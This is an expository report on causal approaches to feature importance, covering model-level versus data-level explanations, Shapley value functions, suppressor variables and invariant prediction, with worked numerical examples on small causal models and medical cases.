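# Causal feature relevance and invariant prediction: explaining machine learning models through the process that generated the data

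## What is being explained: the model or the process behind the data

Feature importance methods score how much each input of a machine learning model matters. Most of the common ones work from the trained model and a sample of data, neither of which shows which variables influence which. Causal approaches to feature relevance add this information, which is needed because an accurate model can depend heavily on a feature that does not cause the outcome. Some compute attributions on a causal graph, a diagram of the direct influences among the variables. Others use invariant prediction: they compare data from several settings, such as different hospitals, and look for predictors whose relation to the outcome stays the same in all of them.

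Chest X-rays are a well-known example. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up on the film. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network for a public collection of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test films for drains and computed the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random film with the condition above a random film without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients who had already been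 treated, rather than the untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

This is only indirect evidence that the network's score depends on the drain, because the experiment compared groups of patients and did not erase drains from films to see whether the score changed. The team also expected the drained cases' better labels and larger numbers to contribute to the gap. The gap varies a good deal between set-ups. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for small classifiers built on a pretrained medical image model.

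Hospitals have also used a model with this kind of input on live patients. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product from 2018, used antibiotics to predict sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results in outside evaluations. The updated version reached AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It is also a different type of model, and each site tuned it on its own records, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the antibiotics. More than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025.

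In the sepsis study, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. The definition of the recorded outcome therefore includes treatment, so a hospital that withheld antibiotics would lower its recorded sepsis rate without making anyone healthier. Anyone asking what affects the outcome needs to specify whether they mean the illness or the recorded label.

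Someone who says that the drain matters for pneumothorax could mean that the network's score changes with the drain, or that X-rays with drains show the condition more often. Both can be true. The speaker could also mean that drains cause the condition, which is false because a drain lets the air out. Drains therefore reduce pneumothorax, even though the two are positively correlated.

### Two distinctions

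In his doctoral thesis *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, Freiesleben (2022) separates these meanings by asking whether an explanation concerns the model or the phenomenon it models, and whether it is associative (about what goes with what) or causal (about what changes when someone intervenes). In his example of stroke prediction, a physician who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features the model relied on. An insurer wants a model that customers cannot easily game. A scientist is looking for unknown predictors of stroke, whether causes or symptoms, and a patient wants to know how to lower her risk. All four would ask for "an explanation", but in general no single explanation meets all their needs.

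Freiesleben's four questions can be answered exactly in a small artificial example. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that admits only visitors whom a model classifies as free of Covid. Half the visitors are vaccinated ($V = 1$). Vaccinated visitors are free of Covid ($Y = 1$) and unvaccinated visitors have it, except in a random 9% of cases, where the reverse holds. Visitors free of Covid have no symptoms ($S = 1$) and those with Covid have symptoms, again with the reverse in a random 5% of cases. A logistic regression on 2,000 simulated visitors had weights of about 3.7 for vaccination and 5.1 for absence of symptoms, and an intercept of about −4.3. With a cut-off at probability 0.5, this model admits everyone without symptoms and turns away everyone with them, whatever their vaccination status. The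 table sets out the four questions for the symptom feature, with $\hat{Y}$ denoting the model's decision.

| Kind of explanation | Question | Use that Freiesleben pairs with it | Answer for symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative, model | How does $S$ go with $\hat{Y}$? | Reliability | The model admits all visitors without symptoms and none with them |
| Causal, model | What does changing $S$ do to $\hat{Y}$? | Robustness | It flips the decision |
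| Associative, phenomenon | How does $S$ go with $Y$? | Knowledge generation | 95% of visitors without symptoms are free of Covid, against 5% of those with symptoms |
| Causal, phenomenon | What does changing $S$ do to $Y$? | Recourse (advice on how to get a better result) | Nothing |

A visitor who suppresses a cough with cough drops gets in but is as infectious as before. König and colleagues find that the model's predictions are correct for roughly 95% of the rejected visitors before they do this and about 5% afterwards, because about 95% of the people with symptoms had Covid and still have it. When the team refitted the model on a mixture of old and new data, the weight on symptoms fell from 5.1 to 3.3, and the model rejected unvaccinated visitors whatever their symptoms.

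In this report, a *model-level explanation* is a statement about what a trained model's output depends on. A *data-level explanation* is a statement about how features and outcome are related in the *data-generating process*, the real mechanism that produced them. Model-level statements are easier to check, since anyone with access to the model can change an input and see the output. But "changing an input" can mean editing a recorded value or changing the fact it records. If a clerk alters the vaccination entry on a visitor's form, the admission decision above never changes. If a doctor actually vaccinates people, fewer catch Covid, fewer have symptoms, and the share the model admits rises from 13% to 87% (0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.869). Both are causal facts about the model's output, but only the vaccination also involves the data-generating process.

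### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* writes the data-generating process as a set of equations, one for each variable:

$$X_j := f_j(\text{direct causes of } X_j,\; U_j)$$

The noise terms $U_j$ are independent of one another and stand for everything the model leaves out. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, because the equation describes how $X_j$ comes about and cannot simply be solved backwards for a cause. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. All graphs here are directed and acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A variable's *parents* are its direct causes, its *ancestors* are its direct and indirect causes, and its *descendants* are the variables it influences, directly or indirectly. In the Covid example the graph is $V \to Y \to S$. Vaccination $V$ is a parent of $Y$ and an ancestor of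 symptoms $S$, and $S$ is a descendant of both $V$ and $Y$.

An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, sets $X$ from outside by replacing its equation with the constant $x$ and leaving every other equation unchanged. The resulting distribution of the outcome is $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. The ordinary conditional distribution $P(Y \mid X = x)$ instead describes the outcome in cases where $X$ took the value $x$ without intervention.

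For symptoms, the conditional and interventional probabilities differ widely. Among visitors without symptoms, the probability of being free of Covid is $P(Y = 1 \mid S = 1) = 0.95$. The intervention $do(S = 1)$ removes the equation that tied symptoms to infection, so the value of $S$ carries no information about $Y$, and the probability of being free of Covid stays at its overall rate of 0.5. For vaccination, $P(Y = 1 \mid V = 1)$ and $P(Y = 1 \mid do(V = 1))$ are both 0.91, because nothing in the model influences both vaccination and infection, and infection does not influence vaccination.

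A feature can predict an outcome without causing it if the outcome causes the feature, as with symptoms, or if the two share a common cause. For example, older people are more likely to own reading glasses and more likely to have a stroke. Learning that a stranger owns reading glasses should therefore raise one's estimate of their stroke risk, even though handing out glasses would not cause strokes. A predictive model trained on records of glasses and strokes learns the conditional distribution of strokes given glasses, but the records alone do not show how much of that association would remain if people were given or denied glasses.

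Getting from data to causal claims therefore takes assumptions, and two of them recur in nearly every method.

*Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. The assumption would fail if the records on glasses and strokes left out age, and an analyst who relied on it could wrongly conclude that glasses cause strokes.

*Faithfulness* is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. It fails if a drug raises blood pressure directly but lowers it by the same amount through weight loss. The drug and blood pressure then look unrelated, even though the drug affects blood pressure.

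An *environment* is a setting, such as a hospital, a period or an experiment, that yields its own data, whose distribution may differ from those of other settings. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers routinely shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the information about which relations are stable across them. Invariant causal prediction needs that information.

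### The Shapley formula

Many attribution methods, causal and non-causal, share a formula from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951. A group of $n$ players earns a joint payoff, and the task is to divide it. A *value function* $v$ gives the payoff $v(T)$ that any subset $T$ of the players could earn by itself. Let the players join one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the payoff rises on arrival. That amount depends on who is already there, so average it over all possible orders of arrival. In symbols, the share of player $i$ is

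$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all players and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $T$ arrive before $i$.

Suppose two players earn 10 and 20 alone and 50 together, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Player 1 adds 10 when arriving first and 50 − 20 = 30 when arriving second, which averages to 20. Player 2 adds 20 when arriving first and 50 − 10 = 40 when arriving second, which averages to 30. These averages are the players' shares, and they sum to 50. The shares always sum to the full group's payoff when the empty group earns nothing. A player who adds nothing to any subset gets zero, and two players who always add the same amount get the same share. Shapley's formula is the only division that has these three properties and also adds each player's shares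 when the payoffs of two games are added.

In machine learning, the players are features and $v(T)$ is the value of knowing or setting the features in $T$. The Shapley formula doesn't define this value, so whether an attribution is causal depends entirely on the choice of $v$. If $v$ is based on the hospital model's output, symptoms receive a large share of the credit. They receive none if $v$ measures the effect of interventions on infection, because adding symptoms to any subset of features doesn't change $v$. There are several competing ways to define $v$ when a model needs all its inputs and only some are known.

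### The running example

The methods are easier to compare on one example small enough to solve by hand. This one is a version of an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, with every noise variance set to 1:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

The three noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and Gaussian where the exact distribution matters. The graph is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. For example, $X_1$ could be exposure to a risk factor, $Y$ the severity of a disease and $X_2$ a symptom score.

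To find the best linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ under squared error, substitute the equations into one another. This gives $\mathrm{Var}(X_1) = 1$, $\mathrm{Var}(X_2) = 3$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = 1$, and for the outcome $\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, Y) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, Y) = 2$. At the minimum, the prediction error must be uncorrelated with both features:

$$a + b = 1, \qquad a + 3b = 2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2b = 1$, so $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.5$. The best predictor is

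$$f(X_1, X_2) = 0.5\,X_1 + 0.5\,X_2$$

and with Gaussian noise no nonlinear function does better. The equal weights have an intuitive source. $X_1$ gives a guess at $Y$ that is off by $N_Y$, $X_2$ gives a guess that is off by $N_2$, and the two errors are independent and equally large, so averaging is the sensible thing to do. The error of the average has variance 0.5. With $X_1$ alone the best achievable error variance is 1, and with $X_2$ alone, at a weight of 2/3, it is 2/3. As a single predictor, then, the effect beats the cause.

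Intervening on the process gives different results. Raising $X_1$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 1. Setting $X_2$ to any value does not change $Y$, because $X_2$ does not appear in the equation for $Y$. Thus $E[Y \mid X_2 = x] = \tfrac{2}{3}x$, while $E[Y \mid do(X_2 = x)] = 0$. For $X_1$, the conditional and interventional expectations both equal $x$.

The claim that $X_1$ and $X_2$ matter equally is therefore true of their weights in $f$ but false of their effects on $Y$. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask more generally "which features matter, and in what sense?" Each possible sense needs an exact definition before anyone can judge a method by it.

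## Four meanings of a relevant feature

Raskutti and colleagues define each kind of relevance by what its absence would mean, just as a statistical test starts from a null hypothesis. They call each definition of absence a *null importance*. People who disagree about how to measure the size of an influence can still agree on what it means to have none, so the definitions can be exact without a common scale. Below, $X_j$ is the feature being assessed and $X_{-j}$ is all the others.

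*Functional relevance* is a property of the prediction function $f$ alone. A feature is functionally irrelevant if some function $g$ of the other features gives the same output everywhere:

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for all } x$$

A weaker version requires this only near a particular input. In the hospital example, vaccination is functionally irrelevant to the admission decision, which depends only on symptoms, but it changes the predicted probability on which that decision is based.

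*Statistical relevance* is a property of the joint distribution of features and outcome, whatever the model. Its measure is the mutual information $I(X_j; Y)$, the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from learning $X_j$, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. A feature is marginally irrelevant if it is uninformative on its own, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds nothing to the other features:

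$$I(X_j; Y) = 0 \quad \text{(marginal)}, \qquad I(X_j; Y \mid X_{-j}) = 0 \quad \text{(conditional)}$$

*Predictive-risk relevance* needs a class of models, such as all linear functions, and a loss, such as squared error. Let $R^*$ be the lowest expected loss that the class can achieve with all features, and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest it can achieve without $X_j$. The feature is irrelevant if

$$R^*_{-j} - R^* = 0$$

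*Leave-one-out importance* estimates this difference by fitting one model with the feature and another without it.

*Causal relevance* is about interventions. A feature is causally irrelevant if the outcome has the same distribution whatever value an intervention gives the feature:

$$P(Y \mid do(X_j = x)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = x')) \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Functional relevance is thus a model-level notion and the other three are data-level, although predictive risk also depends on the chosen class of models.

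### The running example under each definition

In the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the lowest achievable squared error is 0.5 with both features, 2/3 without $X_1$ and 1 without $X_2$. Leaving out the cause therefore raises the error by 1/6 and leaving out the effect raises it by 1/2, so the effect matters three times as much as the cause for prediction.

The same error variances determine the mutual information. For Gaussian variables, it is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which knowing a feature reduces the variance of $Y$. Knowing $X_1$ reduces that variance from 2 to 1, so the mutual information between $X_1$ and $Y$ is half a bit.

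| Meaning | Measure | $X_1$ (cause) | $X_2$ (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Weight in $f$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Statistical, marginal | $I(X_j; Y)$ | 0.50 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Statistical, conditional | $I(X_j; Y \mid \text{other feature})$ | 0.21 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Predictive risk | Rise in squared error without the feature | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Causal | Change in the mean of $Y$ per unit of intervention | 1 | 0 |

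All of these numbers except those in the causal row depend heavily on how accurately $X_2$ reflects $Y$. If the noise in the symptom score had variance 0.1 instead of 1, leaving out $X_1$ would increase the prediction error by only about 0.004, while leaving out $X_2$ would increase it by 0.91. The effect of exposure on the disease would not change. A cause can therefore have a low predictive score simply because another feature measures its effect accurately.

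### When the meanings agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these notions coincide under sufficient, though not necessary, conditions.

Functional and conditional relevance agree if the outcome is an exact function of the features, $Y = f(X)$, and no feature is redundant, meaning that each still varies when all the others are fixed. The proof also requires $f to be reasonably smooth and the feature to take a full range of values. When features are redundant, the two kinds of relevance can easily disagree. For example, if $B$ is an exact copy of a measurement $A$ and $Y = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B$, both features are functionally relevant because the function uses them, but neither is conditionally relevant because it adds no information once the other is known.

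For predictive risk and conditional relevance to agree, the model class must contain the true conditional distribution of the outcome, and the loss must be a strictly proper score, which only the true probabilities minimise. Suppose $Y = A^2$, with $A$ uniform between −1 and 1, and the data also contain $B = A^2$. Once $A$ is known, $B$ adds no information about $Y$, but a linear model cannot square $A$, so it predicts far worse without $B$. Under squared error, only the predicted mean matters, so a feature that changes the spread of the outcome but not its mean gets a score of zero.

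Marginal and causal relevance agree if the feature's value was assigned at random. Clinical trials rely on this, because when treatment is assigned at random, nothing else can explain a difference between the groups. In the running example, the symptom score $X_2$ arose from the disease $Y$ rather than being assigned. A trial that randomised symptom scores would find no association between them and the disease.

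When the features are independent of one another, a conditionally irrelevant feature is also marginally irrelevant, but a marginally irrelevant feature can still be conditionally relevant. The *exclusive-or* function is an example. Let $X_j$ and $X_k$ be two independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let $Y = 1$ if exactly one of them is 1, and $Y = 0$ otherwise. Whether $X_j$ is 0 or 1, $Y$ equals 1 with probability one half, so $X_j$ alone provides zero bits of information about $Y$. Once $X_k$ is known, $X_j$ determines $Y$ exactly and provides one bit, which is all the information there is about $Y$.

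The example also shows a weakness in the causal definition. If the two coins cause $Y$, setting one of them by hand still leaves $Y$ at even odds, so each coin is causally irrelevant by the formula above, even though turning over either coin always changes the outcome. Yet the paper classifies exclusive-or features as causally relevant in its simulations. That label fits a definition that allows interventions on several features at once, $P(Y \mid do(X_j, X_k))$. Such a definition seems better when causes interact.

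### What the best predictor selects

An ideal predictor needs the features in the *Markov blanket* of $Y$, the smallest set that makes all other features uninformative about $Y$. The blanket normally consists of the outcome's direct causes (its parents in the causal graph), its children and the children's other parents. Using only the direct causes would double the squared error in the running example, from 0.5 to 1.

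This follows from the rules for reading independence off a causal graph, which *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) sets out. Information travels along paths, which may follow arrows in either direction. A path through a variable $Z$ is open if the arrows at $Z$ run in one direction ($\to Z \to$) or both lead away from it ($\leftarrow Z \to$), and knowing $Z$ closes the path. If both arrows point into $Z$ ($\to Z \leftarrow$), $Z$ is a *collider*, and the path is closed unless $Z$ or a descendant of $Z$ is known. Two variables are independent if every path between them is closed.

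Suppose the parents and children of $Y$ are known. Every path from $Y$ to a more distant feature starts at a parent or a child. A path through a parent is closed, because the parent cannot be a collider on it. A path that continues from a child to one of the child's effects is closed for the same reason. But a path that goes from a child to another of the child's parents is open at the child, because the child is a collider on that path and is known. That other parent therefore carries information about $Y$. Once all such parents are known too, the paths beyond them are closed, and more distant features add no information about $Y$.

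The blanket differs from the set of causes because it includes features that do not influence $Y$, namely the children of $Y$ and their other parents, and leaves out causes that act only through other measured features. For example, if a factory's emissions determined the exposure $X_1$, closing the factory would reduce the disease, but emissions data would not improve a prediction that already used $X_1$. This comparison covers only new cases from the same distribution, not how well blanket features predict in a changed environment.

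### Suppressor variables

The children's other parents are the least intuitive members of the blanket. Let $D$ be independent of $Y$, and let the two features be

$$X_3 = D, \qquad X_4 = Y + D$$

The graph is $Y \to X_4 \leftarrow X_3$. The difference $X_4 - X_3$ equals $Y$, so the perfect predictor gives $X_4$ a weight of 1 and $X_3$ a weight of −1. Yet $X_3$ is independent of $Y$ and has no effect on it. If $Y$ and $X_3$ are Gaussian with variance 1, the squared error is 0 with both features, 0.5 with $X_4$ alone and 1 with $X_3$ alone, which is no better than guessing the mean. Statisticians call a feature like $X_3$ a *suppressor* because it helps remove noise from another feature.

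*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version. Suppose a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model uses age to estimate the patient's normal reading. An importance score for age could then mislead a doctor into thinking that older people get the disease more often.

The sign of a score can also mislead. In an example from Martin and Haufe, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the measured glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for every unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The expected glucose is 133 for a healthy patient who ate 120 units of carbohydrate, and also for a diabetic patient who ate 20. At a given glucose level, diabetes is therefore less likely if the patient ate more carbohydrate, and Shapley values give carbohydrates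 a negative score. A careless reader could conclude from this score that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out which attribution methods credit a suppressor. In their set-up the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature $A$ equals the outcome plus Gaussian noise, and feature $B$ is noise only. The two noise terms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best classifier is linear, with weights

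$$w_A = \alpha, \qquad w_B = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, values that the paper uses for illustration, the weight on the useless feature is slightly larger in size than the weight on the informative one.

| Method | What it computes | Result for the suppressor $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradient | Change in output per unit change in the feature | $w_B$ |
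| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature | $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$ |
| Partial dependence | Average output with the feature set to a given value | Varies with $B$ |
| LIME | Weights of a simple model fitted around one input | Proportional to $w_B$ |
| SHAP | Shapley values of the model's output | Not zero |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change in the input that flips the decision | Changes $B$ as well as $A$ |
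| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among cases that have a given value | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of the M-plot | 0 |

The methods in the last three rows measure how the output varies with $B$ across real cases, where $A$ varies with $B$. The weight on $B$ is just large enough to cancel the noise the features share, so the output and $B$ are uncorrelated. The other methods change $B$ without letting $A$ vary with it as it does in real cases, except for the conditional version of SHAP, which compares the prediction from both features with the prediction from $A$ alone.

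*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, an earlier benchmark by Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), applied the same idea to synthetic images in which some pixels carried only a distractor signal. Most of the methods tested, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, could not distinguish suppressor pixels from informative ones. Both experiments are linear and include suppressors by design, so they show that the error is possible but not how often it occurs in practice.

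Haufe and colleagues conclude that an attribution method should have the *statistical association property*, which means that it gives non-zero scores only to features that are associated with the outcome on their own. They regard this property as necessary for checking models, making scientific discoveries and finding targets for intervention. They also warn against a popular test of attribution methods, which deletes the top-scoring features and checks whether accuracy falls. Deleting a suppressor reduces accuracy, so a method that gives suppressors high scores passes the test.

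This requirement is too strict as a general rule. If a laboratory in the blood-pressure example wants to know whether it can stop recording age, the answer is no, and a score of zero for age would be wrong. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) treats conditional association as a separate question. A doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease and also which ones a prediction needs, and no single score can answer both questions. The property also conflicts with one of the uses that Haufe and colleagues have in mind, discovering diseases that arise from an interaction of several genes. If two genes acted like the two coins in the exclusive-or example, a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero, even though together they would determine the disease. Martin and Haufe accept that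 scoring features one at a time misses interactions. Giving a suppressor a nonzero score is a mistake only if the reader takes the score to mean marginal or causal relevance, though many readers probably do.

The distinction also matters for fairness. Suppose $X_3$ is a protected attribute such as age. The predictor $X_4 - X_3$ depends on age as a function, but its output is statistically independent of age, so it satisfies the fairness criterion called demographic parity. If a developer deletes $X_3$ to make the model fairer, the best remaining predictor is $0.5X_4 = 0.5Y + 0.5D$, whose output has a correlation of about 0.71 with age.

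### When a score is evidence about the data

Researchers often compute importance scores to learn about the world rather than the model. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this scientific inference, as opposed to auditing a model. In their example, a researcher predicts the mathematics grades of Portuguese pupils. In a linear model whose only input is the grade in Portuguese, the coefficient of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91) directly describes how the two grades are associated, provided the model's assumptions hold. A neural network with all the available features reduced the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about pupils or schools. Freiesleben and colleagues propose starting from a question about the conditional distribution of the outcome given the features,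 using the whole model to estimate the answer, and quantifying the uncertainty.

Permutation importance can be high for a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. The method shuffles one feature across cases and measures how much the model's error rises. Shuffling breaks the feature's link with the outcome, but also its links with the other features, and either can raise the error. Ewald and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is pure noise, the two features are identical copies and the model predicts their difference. The model always outputs zero, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling one copy makes the two features differ, which raises the error to 3 and gives the shuffled feature an importance of 2.

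They show that a non-zero permutation score does prove marginal association if the feature is independent of the other features given the outcome. A feature with no association to the outcome would then be independent of everything else, so shuffling it would change nothing. The running example meets this condition because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are connected only through $Y$. Their permutation scores are 0.5 and 1.5, the same one-to-three ratio as for leaving them out, and both are evidence of association. The suppressor example violates the condition because $X_3$ and $Y$ together determine $X_4$. In that example, $X_3$ has a permutation score of 2 but no association with the outcome.

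A variant called conditional feature importance replaces the feature's values with random draws from its distribution given the other features. If the feature adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide, the replacement data have the same distribution as the original data, so the error cannot change. A non-zero score is therefore evidence of conditional association, even if the model is poor. This holds only if the draws come from the right distribution, which is hard to ensure with many features.

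Scores of zero are weaker evidence, because a model may have failed to learn a relation that exists. Two sound methods can also disagree. Ewald and colleagues fitted a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 features, and it explained 90% of the variance on test data. Permutation and leave-one-out importance still ranked the main features differently. This could be because features such as season and temperature overlap, so a model refitted without one can use the other instead.

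Raskutti and colleagues tested a range of methods on ten simulated mechanisms. Each mechanism had 18 features, six with a designed role and 12 that were independent noise, and the team drew seven data sets at each of three sizes (50, 500 and 5,000 cases). For methods that explain a given function, the team supplied the true function so that fitting errors would not affect the comparison. For each meaning of relevance, they computed the share of a method's total importance that fell on irrelevant features.

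In one mechanism, three features drove the outcome and each had a highly correlated stand-in. Simple correlation gave high scores to the stand-ins. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial one built to have the same dependence on the others, scored them near zero, and did so more reliably in larger samples. In another mechanism, both features in each correlated pair affected the outcome. Leave-one-out importance scored all of them near zero, because a model without one feature could still use the other. It should in principle detect the exclusive-or features, but it missed them because the fitted models had not learned the interaction. In a third mechanism, made up of causal chains, SAGE, a Shapley method based on prediction error, gave credit to the early links. This is a failure if the question is which features are needed for prediction, but not if the question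 is which features cause the outcome.

The scoring is also flawed because, in the mechanism with correlated pairs, the paper classes one member of each pair as causally irrelevant, although the outcome is generated from the average of the two. Setting either one would shift the outcome, so both are causally relevant by the paper's definition.

The team also applied 12 methods to real data on 461 breast tumours, 362 ductal and 99 lobular. The 300 features measured gene activity, small regulatory RNA molecules and proteins. A random forest predicted the tumour type with an AUC of 0.77 in cross-validation. The team rescaled each method's scores to a common total, then looked for the main ways the methods differed. One difference, which accounted for 80.1% of the variation, was between methods that spread importance over many features and those that concentrated it on a few. Another, which accounted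 for 13.8%, seemed to be between methods aimed at conditional relevance and those aimed at functional relevance. For example, the protein beta-catenin scored highly on integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path between two inputs, but knockoffs detected no information in it beyond what the other features provided. Knockoffs ranked one of the small RNA molecules highly, although the forest's average prediction hardly changed with it.

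Nobody knows the right answer for these tumours, so the disagreement cannot show which method is best. The definitions also don't account for all of the disagreement, because the methods based on predictive risk used a different type of model from the random forest.

### Why these claims are not yet causal

Even a perfect estimate of conditional relevance would not show which features influence the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues make this point against attempts to read such results causally: without further assumptions they describe only associations. The running example shows how complete the ambiguity can be. Suppose the data came from a process that runs the other way:

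$$X_2 = M_2, \qquad Y = \tfrac{2}{3}X_2 + M_Y, \qquad X_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + M_1$$

with independent Gaussian noise terms of variance 3, 2/3 and 1/2. Multiplying out gives $\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \tfrac{4}{9} \cdot 3 + \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$, as before, and all the other variances and covariances also match the original. For Gaussian variables with mean zero, these numbers fix the entire joint distribution. The best predictor is again $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, and every entry in the table for the running example stays the same except those in the causal row. There, $X_1$ drops from 1 to 0 and $X_2$ rises from 0 to 2/3.

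No amount of data from this distribution, and no importance method applied to it, can distinguish the two processes. Randomly assigning $X_1$ and checking whether $Y$ changes could distinguish them, as could background knowledge, for instance that the exposure came years before the disease.

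## Which distribution replaces a missing feature

To compute the Shapley values of a prediction, an analyst needs the model's output for every subset of known features, but most models accept only complete inputs. For example, a model fitted on exposure and a symptom score gives no output if the symptom score is blank. The usual solution is to fill the blank with many values in turn and average the outputs. Researchers disagree about where these values should come from.

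Suppose a model predicts house prices from the number of bedrooms and the floor area, and an analyst wants its output for a house with five bedrooms and an unknown area. One option is to draw floor areas from all houses, including one-room flats. Another is to draw them only from houses with five bedrooms. In symbols, let $T$ be the set of known features, $x_T$ their values in the case at hand and $X_{\bar T}$ the missing features. The *marginal* value function draws the missing features from their overall distribution, and the *conditional* value function draws them from their distribution given the known ones:

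$$v_{\text{marg}}(T) = E\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(T) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr]$$

The marginal and conditional distributions are the same when the features are independent. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional", but the intervention is on the model's inputs, not on the world.

### Both versions on the running example

In the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the predictor $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ outputs 1.5 for a case with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. Its average output is 0, so the two features' attributions must sum to 1.5.

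| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $X_2 = 2$ | 1 | 4/3 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The marginal column replaces a missing feature with its overall mean of 0, which is enough here because the model is linear. The conditional column replaces it with its mean given the known feature. Among cases with $X_1 = 1$, the mean of $X_2$ is 1, so the average output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Among cases with $X_2 = 2$, the mean of $X_1$ is 2/3, so the average output is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3.

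Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the Shapley values:

$$\phi_1^{\text{marg}} = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{marg}} = 1$$

$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12\bigl(1.5 - \tfrac43\bigr) = \tfrac{7}{12}, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac{11}{12}$$

Neither pair matches the effects on the outcome. Setting $X_1$ to 1 raises the expected value of $Y$ by 1, and setting $X_2$ to 2 doesn't change it, yet both methods give $X_2$ the larger share. No other rule for filling in missing features would fix this mismatch using only the model and the data distribution, because it would give the same numbers for the reversed process described earlier, $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$, where cause and effect are swapped.

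### The causal argument for the marginal version

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the SHAP method in 2017, defined it with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so their software approximated them with marginal ones, which is exact only for independent features. Other researchers then set out to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that the software had been right all along and the definition was wrong. Their argument has four premises:

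1. The quantity to explain is the output of the model, not the real outcome that the model predicts.
2. The model's inputs are distinct from the real features they record, just as the vaccination entry on the hospital's form was distinct from the vaccination itself.
3. The inputs cause the output and do not influence one another. Typing a different exposure leaves the symptom field as it was.
4. To ask what some inputs contribute is to ask what the output would be if someone set those inputs and left the others alone.

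It follows that the inputs nobody sets keep their overall joint distribution. With $\hat Y$ for the model's output,

$$E\bigl[\hat Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr] = E\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr]$$

which is the marginal value function.

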